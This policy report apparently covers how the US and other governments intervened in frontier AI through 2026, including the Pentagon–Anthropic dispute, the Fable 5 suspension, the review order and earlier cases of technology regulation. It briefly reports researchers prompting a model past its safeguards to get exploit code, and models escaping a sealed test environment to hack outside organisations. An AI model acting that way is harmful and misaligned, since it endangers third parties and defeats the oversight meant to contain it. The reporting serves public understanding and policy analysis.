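Cheng and his co-authors gave practical reasons to expect the government to stop short of buying AI companies. Some of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work was hard to separate from the rest of their business. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead. Buying a company would be an unnecessary expense if the government could meet its needs through security rules, a few board seats and control of chips.

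One commenter objected that contracts and ordinary oversight are too mild to count as any kind of nationalisation, since most industries face a good deal of regulation. The authors agreed. If every reporting rule counts, soft nationalisation is almost certain, but the term then means little more than that governments will regulate AI. The more interesting claim is that many small powers could together let officials decide what a laboratory builds and releases.

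Existing law allows some of this. As The Cairo Review notes, President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. But in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. A president may therefore need Congress for at least some of the severe versions in the table.

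A dispute in 2026 came closer to the severe end. The government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, after officials came to believe someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business had apparently alerted officials, and that cloud companies, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision together. Nobody had clearly settled who could delay or restrict a frontier model. Still, the government briefly decided whether the public could use a commercial product, which is an element of state control.

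The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government has less need to seize AI laboratories because it has far more power over its companies. Officials can already steer the laboratories through data rules, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. A takeover could also drive away the engineers who make the laboratories valuable.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest test so far of how the US government treats a laboratory that refuses it. Anthropic had been an eager supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks, where agencies used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation.

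The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either, DW reported. By his account, the dispute was more about who would decide how the military could use Claude than about any planned operation.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday, 27 February 2026. TechRadar reported that he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Anthropic still refused, and Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger to it.

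The government chose to exclude Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

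Because the department relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her concerned adversaries who might compromise national security systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that the designation was invalid under that statute and that it violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Her permanent injunction stopped the broader ban.

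The government did better in Washington, where a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to pause the second designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges worried about "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute behind this designation, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the majority therefore held that a supplier needn't be hostile to be designated.

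The majority pointed to Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in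 three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### How close was this to state control?

Excluding a company is nearly the opposite of taking it over. Hegseth threatened compulsion, but the actions that reached the courts excluded Anthropic and left it free to build what it liked. The Pentagon could do this partly because it had other suppliers. Common Dreams reported during the dispute that the Pentagon had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was close to one with Google. This fits Tabarrok's picture of the government as a demanding customer.

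But a customer that can also bar other companies from dealing with a supplier has considerable power over it. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the September ruling may let the government turn a law associated with hostile suppliers on domestic companies whose terms obstruct it. If so, to avoid the same treatment, a laboratory might give officials what they want without a takeover. Cheng and his co-authors listed contracts as a way to draw laboratories closer, but not blacklisting as a way to change their terms.

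The exclusion was also far from complete. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Less than two weeks later, unwire.hk reports, Anthropic opened a newer version of Mythos to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams on Amazon's government cloud. Different parts of the government evidently wanted different things from the company, which makes it hard to speak of a national security state with a single plan.

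The two exceptions alone may not have caused the break. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the company's account. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon can accept similar limits on paper, and the dispute may have been more about how Anthropic enforced its limits, or about the company's politics.

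Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, makes a serious argument that a company can decline military work but can't embed itself in military systems and still keep a private veto over lawful operations. Aschenbrenner makes much the same point about command. But the dispute gives people who want safe AI reason to worry about what the state might use its control for. The department was trying to remove a developer's restrictions, and nothing it demanded would have made the models safer.

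The dispute can't show whether Aschenbrenner is right, because he predicts what officials will do once they believe that superintelligence is close and will decide wars. Hegseth didn't need to believe this to want a supplier that imposed no conditions, so his not taking over the laboratory is weak evidence of what a frightened government would do.

### The forecast for 2027–28

Aschenbrenner predicted that the project would be under way by "late 26/27/28". The first part of that period has arrived, and there is still no merged laboratory or secure site for its researchers. But two years remain, and some of the warning signs he described have begun to appear. According to Gupta, US officials have disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards.

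The Cairo Review also sees the late 2020s as the important period, but it expects the laboratories to stay private while working more and more like regulated strategic infrastructure. In 2026 it judged that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization". The government could go further if a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learn of a major advance too late, the military comes to depend on frontier models, or there is a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review reads as contingency planning.

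The two forecasts may differ mainly in timing. In a later reply to a commenter, Cheng conceded that full nationalisation could be the eventual outcome, but thought that policymakers might take three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers, and would use partial measures in the meantime.

Buying an AI laboratory has become more expensive. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and valuations published around then range from about $1.27 trillion (Adevărul) to almost $2 trillion (a CNBC interview relayed by Freedom Bunker). A government that wanted to own the company would have to deal with its public shareholders, but it could restrict the company's chips or next release without buying any shares.

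## What have governments done so far?

The United States is a hard test for the claim that governments will inevitably intervene in AI, because President Trump returned to office in 2025 intending to intervene less. Within a year and a half, his administration was testing frontier models before their release and had forced one off the market. Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI safety.

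### The retreat of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would drop a Biden rule on AI exports, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

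Republicans in Congress also tried to keep states from regulating AI themselves. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The White House then pursued part of the same goal without Congress, through the December order against state laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

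A prediction in January 2025 that Washington would act on AI would have come true by December, mostly because of repeals. The Senate vote on the moratorium is more informative because it shows that blocking rules also takes political support, and that the moratorium's backers didn't have enough.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the bug-finding model it withheld from general release. By early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

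The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added the other major American laboratories. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments. The tests look for national security risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that developers sometimes hand over versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can look for these risks. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result.

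Officials were also considering an order that would have required developers to get approval before releasing a model. Some publicly compared this to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But even the May draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

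Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. The government could now examine a model for at most 30 days before its release to outside partners, down from 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The final version also added the commerce secretary to the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, thought Sacks had perhaps got his way on the delay but lost overall, because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

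This case strongly supports the inevitability argument. Opponents of the order delayed it by twelve days, while lobbying over its terms cut the review period by two-thirds. Still, some of these people could phone the president, and most outsiders who want to improve a policy can't.

### What happens in a review

The order's review process concerns what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer and officials can choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

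In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before release to those other partners, not before public release as several press accounts say, so the public might wait much longer. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), thought the order set up significant machinery for a voluntary scheme, and BGR noted the industry's fear that officials would later make the scheme compulsory.

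Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. The White House said it had met the deadline but declined to publish the resulting framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

According to partial accounts from people briefed on the framework, it covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes the tests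 more realistic, but any serious problem then turns up when the company has the most to lose from a delay.

A month later, sources still did not know basic things such as how to approach the government or who would review the models. One person said the definition amounts to officials telling the industry "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

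The framework leaves out open models, the gap that commenters on Barnett's 2023 forecast had worried about. An open model that could break into a hospital's computers would fall outside the review, and nobody could recall it after its release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at a lobbying firm, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced open models from China. Smaller and open-source laboratories fear that the framework will entrench closed models that carry an informal seal of government approval.

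Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objects to making release the main point at which models are checked. Companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so they will press for any required pre-launch tests to be short. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she proposes regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. A breach the following month gave her proposal some support, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

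### The Fable suspension

A government directive directly caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

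Officials prohibited only foreign access, but Anthropic shut the model down entirely because it had no other quick way to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used export controls to block the model altogether. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried, and failed, to get Anthropic to pause the release.

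The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security, Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law that lets it privately notify a company by letter that an activity needs a licence because it may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before used one to bar foreign nationals everywhere from a commercial AI model.

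The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. If that is accurate, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and its account is much more detailed than the government's.

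The two sides settled the matter quickly. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

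Safety may not have been the only motive. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth, who was already fighting Anthropic over its military work, celebrated the directive. Sacks maintained that the only purpose was to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon", according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Safety concerns and hostility to Anthropic could both have played a part, since an official who disliked the company would have been quicker to believe an alarming report about its product.

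### Review or approval?

The newsletter Transformer concluded from the Fable case that "you need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model." It said truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but it called the Fable case the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. On 26 June OpenAI offered only a limited preview, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news". By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model the next day. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration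 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It also considers the two main kinds of regulation in Biden's order small by comparison.

There is a legal objection to calling this licensing. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* said that existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making a company submit a model. That may well be right, but the June directive avoided the problem, because the government didn't need the power to demand a model before release if it could make the company withdraw it afterwards. Reason similarly argued that the clause against mandatory licensing means little if a model released without clearance can suddenly face severe restrictions.

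Developers in June had to seek something like permission, but "approval" isn't quite the right word for it either, because they didn't get the security of a normal licence. Such a licence sets out what its holder may do and gives the holder grounds for appeal if an official changes his mind. US and British officials had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but this did not protect the company from the directive.

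It is hard to judge how far this power extends. Export controls worked so well against Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. A company that verified its users' nationality could keep serving Americans under the same directive, and it might challenge the directive in court. The most informative test would come if a developer released a covered model over officials' objections.

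In September, Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public and said it was giving the government early access voluntarily, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* adds that a wider release would wait until US agencies and selected partners had finished testing. Google had its own reasons for caution, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have released the model widely without the government's review.

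The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. A president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other's, or hold back one company while approving its competitor. These abuses are hypothetical, but secrecy makes them hard to rule out, and anyone reassured that governments will step in should take that risk into account.

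### The July breach and the September accord

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then confirmed that its models had hacked into other organisations three times. Safety researchers had long worried that AI systems would do harm like this without being asked to.

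The White House completed its review framework soon after the breaches, but they can't explain why it exists, because Trump had already ordered it and set its deadline on 2 June. The breaches didn't lead to public reporting either. In September the framework still had no standard for telling the public about incidents.

The accord of 29 September looks more like a response. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams to do so, work with outside auditors and appoint an independent committee to oversee this work. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, but no court can enforce it.

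A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His task is to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence, a goal that could easily conflict with slowing down for safety.

On 3 December officials met the companies and set the first deadlines, which CNA reports from a White House statement:

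- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." That wording closely fits the July breaches, and it addresses what safety researchers fear much more directly than the review process in the June order does. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, though it may annoy the president, which matters after the Fable suspension.

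As of 4 December 2026, the United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI safety, so no federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or meet a safety standard before releasing it. Ordinary laws, such as the one against hacking, still apply, and the June directive bound Anthropic while it lasted. Several bills and drafts are circulating in Congress, but there is no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

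### The states and the other governments

Some American states have adopted part of the AI regulation that the federal government hasn't. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Such rules are binding, but they mostly require disclosure and let the company decide what level of safety is sufficient.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must also reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to regulators. For the first year, the EU could do little about a company that ignored these duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a provider up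 to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, these are the kind of binding safety rules that Barnett predicted for the United States. But they have a serious weakness, which Just Security pointed out in a discussion of Mythos: the Act is vague about what type of mitigation it requires, and how much. A company could document its model thoroughly, take modest precautions and reasonably argue that it had complied. The first disputes over what counts as enough mitigation will determine how strict the rules are in practice.

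China has required companies to file generative AI services with its internet regulator since 2023. Its rules are binding, and the state can also steer its AI labs informally in many ways. But the rules deal largely with the content services provide to the public, so they are little guide to whether Beijing would stop a model that was dangerous for other reasons.

Britain has no frontier AI law and no government bill for one. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies. In May the New York Times described Britain as having a system for blocking models. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz corrected this in *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, writing that the reviews are voluntary and that laboratories cooperate because they find the reviews useful.

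The table sets the record on 4 December 2026 against the three meanings of "inevitable".

| Government | Some intervention | Binding safety rules for frontier AI | State control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | Yes | No general rule; one directive to one company, lifted after 18 days | Brief and partial: officials decided who could use certain models |
| US states | Yes | Some, mainly on disclosure and incident reporting | No |
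| European Union | Yes | Yes, enforceable since August 2026, but vague on mitigation | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No; testing is voluntary | No |
| China | Yes | Binding rules, aimed largely at content | Strong influence over private companies |

Every government would also have scored a yes for some intervention in 2025, so that column is nearly useless as a test. The column on binding rules counts against the view that such rules follow automatically from powerful AI. The US federal government has no general safety rules for the American companies that built Mythos and GPT-5.6. The EU adopted its law in 2024, well before Mythos. British officials helped test Fable 5, but that access hasn't led to a law.

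The column on state control slightly supports Aschenbrenner's view. The White House had promised to leave AI companies alone but ended up deciding which customers could use their products. However, it did this only for particular releases and for a few weeks at a time, and neither company lost control of its research.

### What caused the turn of 2026?

The capability of new AI models best explains the timing of the June order. The administration had resisted rules for more than a year, but within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos in April, officials were considering new rules. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, Axios and the Center for American Progress all treat the new models as the catalyst.

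The order's content also suggests that safety advocates were not behind it. Its review process measures cyber capabilities, which Mythos had demonstrated, but not deception or loss of control, which advocates had been warning about for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety under Biden, such as encoding human values in models, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

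The July breaches came too late to have caused the order, but they may well have caused parts of the accord, given how closely the December wording matches them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many AI executives were also saying that autumn that governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI.

Capability can't be the whole explanation, because officials had to react to it. According to Mowshowitz, the New York Times attributed the change of course partly to a change of staff. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken over the duties Sacks left. If Sacks had still been in charge in April, the same model might have led to a weaker order, or to none for some time.

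The officials also had earlier work to build on. CAISI already knew how to test models, and Anthropic had begun cooperating with government testers nearly two years earlier. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble tasks in the Biden order he had revoked. People who argued for government testing in 2023 may therefore deserve some credit for what a sceptical administration was able to do in 2026.

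Anthropic's role is the hardest to classify. It withheld Mythos and publicly explained why, and it says it then spent weeks working with officials as they developed the approach behind the order. A laboratory less interested in safety might have released a similar model without announcing what it could do, and the US government might have learned about it from an attack. Because Anthropic also campaigns for regulation, its announcement was a kind of advocacy as well as a report of what the model could do.

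Mowshowitz wrote in May that government action of this sort was inevitable "once those involved understand" what frontier models can do, even if it didn't happen this time. The order came within weeks, so his forecast looks good. But it depends on officials understanding the models, and they may need advocates to explain them. How quickly that happens could decide whether the action comes in time.

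The dates of the White House's early drafts would help show what prompted the order. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* points out that Anthropic announced Mythos nearly 60 days before Trump signed the order, and had surely told the government well before that. If officials began drafting as soon as they learned privately what the model could do, its capability was the main cause. If they began only after the public announcement, the publicity mattered too. If a draft existed before anyone in government had heard of Mythos, someone had already been laying the groundwork for an order.

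Congress may provide better evidence of how much campaigning influences AI law. The Associated Press reports that a new advocacy group called Irreplaceable has just launched a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development. Nat Purser, who works on policy at a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told the news agency that public engagement and new state laws had made her more optimistic about federal rules. If Congress passes a safety law in a year without a major incident or a leap in capability, campaigners will have a strong claim to credit for it. The cause of a law passed just after another breach would be harder to identify, because someone would still have had to write the bill beforehand.

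## How did governments respond to earlier technologies?

The United States has usually made binding rules for technologies that frightened people, but it has sometimes taken decades. Relying on government intervention in AI as inevitable only works if the rules come before the danger, so how long they take matters as much as whether they are made.

According to RWTH Aachen, a German university, international regulation of technology began in 1865, when the International Telegraph Union was founded in Paris. The university says every major technology since then has led to calls for new international laws and organisations. That may well be true, but governments pass far fewer laws than people call for.

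Eight American cases give a better test. For each, the table shows how long it took to get the first general federal rule that the government could enforce by law. The count starts when the technology came into wide use, or when officials, legislators or scientists raised a serious concern.

| Case | Clock starts | First general binding federal rule | Delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
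| Nuclear power | US drops atomic bombs on Japan, 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 year | The bomb |
| Civil aviation | Regular US airmail begins, 1918 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 8 years | Crashes, and an industry that wanted federal rules |
| Car safety | Ford launches the Model T, 1908 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 | 58 years | Ralph Nader's book on unsafe cars, and General Motors' investigation of him |
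| Drugs: proof of safety | First bill reaches the Senate, 1933 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 5 years | A medicine that killed 107 people |
| Drugs: proof that they work | Senate hearings on the drug industry begin, 1959 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 1962 | 3 years | Birth defects from thalidomide |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists call for a pause in some experiments, 1974 | None for the research itself; funding guidelines in 1976 | Over 50 years so far | Scientists' own warnings led to the guidelines |
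| Online privacy and social media | Federal Trade Commission asks Congress for a privacy law, 2000 | No general law by early 2026 | Over 25 years so far | – |
| Nanotechnology | President Clinton announces a national research programme, 2000 | Environmental Protection Agency reporting rule, 2017 | 17 years | No disaster; the agency used powers it already had |

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines for it. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but private companies were legally free to ignore them. Agencies later applied existing laws to engineered crops and medicines, but Congress never passed a law for the research itself. Congress has passed only narrow laws on online privacy, such as a 1998 law on data about children under 13 and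 a 2025 law on posting intimate images without the subject's consent.

### How often rules came

Six of the eight cases ended in a general binding rule, which moderately supports the view that governments eventually regulate technologies that worry people.

The history of earlier technologies is weaker support for the view that governments adopt strong safety rules. The nanotechnology rule mostly required companies to report what they were making. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came before there were any nuclear power stations, and it dealt mainly with secrecy and government ownership. Congress did not let private companies run reactors under licence until 1954.

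Lists like this one also favour technologies that governments did regulate, because a law often leaves behind an agency that tells its story. Hamburg, for example, was head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when she wrote *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone* about the 1962 amendments. A failed bill has no such agency to commemorate it, so a case like human cloning is easy to forget. Cloning alarmed many people after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and the House voted to ban human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but Congress never passed a ban.

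The comparisons that AI researchers choose may add to the problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, which has the shortest delay in the table. Someone who reads mostly these works could easily expect governments to move faster than they usually do.

Governments that pass no law haven't always failed, though. The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA paused some of their experiments and met at Asilomar, in California, in 1975 to agree on precautions. Congress then didn't pass the bills proposed to regulate the research, as scientists became less worried and lobbied against them. The epidemics some people feared never happened. So counting laws doesn't show how often governments neglected a real danger.

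### How long they took

The delays range from one year to 58. In the six cases that ended in a general rule, the median was 6.5 years. The other two still have no such rule after more than 17 years, and including them raises the median to 12.5. Eight hand-picked cases can't give a reliable average, but they show that long delays are not unusual.

The length of the delay also depends greatly on the starting date. Car safety regulation came 58 years after the Model T, but less than a year after Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The 1938 drug law passed five years after the first bill and about eight months after the elixir sulfanilamide deaths. Aviation's delay grows from eight years to 23 if we count from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903.

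Which of these dates to use depends on the purpose. For someone worried about a catastrophe, the first credible warning makes the most sense. Measuring from the disaster shows how quickly a government learned from it, but that matters little if people can't recover.

### Why rules come late and then suddenly

Political scientists have tried to explain why governments can ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. The best-known explanation is the multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon published in 1984. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a way to explain policymaking when people can reasonably see the same problem in different ways.

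Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately:

- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a thing government should fix.
- In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals.
- In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do.

A policy window opens when attention, a ready solution and political support coincide for a short time. Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that a crisis can open a window, and so can policy entrepreneurs, who look for chances to get an issue onto the agenda. They may be visible lobbyists and campaigners, or analysts and academics who work mostly out of public view.

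The 1938 drug law fits this account well. The FDA recommended a complete revision of the 1906 law in 1933, and a bill reached the Senate that year. The agency also had an exhibit, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors", of harmful products that companies could legally sell. Even so, the bill stalled for five years.

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug without testing it for safety. The solvent was a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and according to the FDA, the medicine killed more than 100 people in 15 states that September and October. The public outcry pushed the bill through Congress and, according to the FDA, led to changes in its drug provisions to prevent a recurrence. President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938.

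In 1962 the United States tightened its drug laws after a disaster that occurred mostly in Europe. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that some women took during pregnancy, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market, although about 20,000 American patients had taken it in a clinical trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In July, news reports about her work increased public support for stricter drug laws. President Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October, less than three months later.

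Again, Congress already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings largely out of concern about drug prices, but most of his pricing provisions didn't survive, and the law became known instead for requiring companies to show that their drugs worked. In both cases the disaster affected what the law said as well as whether it passed. That is encouraging for people who work on the content of policy, as long as they have a good draft ready before the disaster, because public attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch.

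Signé notes a long-running question about whether researchers can use Kingdon's framework to make testable predictions or only to describe what happened. Once a law has passed, it is easy to say that a policy window was open.

It also concentrates on how issues reach the agenda, but many proposals fail after that. Signé describes a later version, by Herweg and colleagues, that divides the process into two windows. An agenda window produces a proposal, and a decision window must then open for the proposal to pass. Vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter much more in the second window. Frontier AI has clearly reached the agenda in Washington, where several bills are circulating, but none has become law.

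### Long quiet periods

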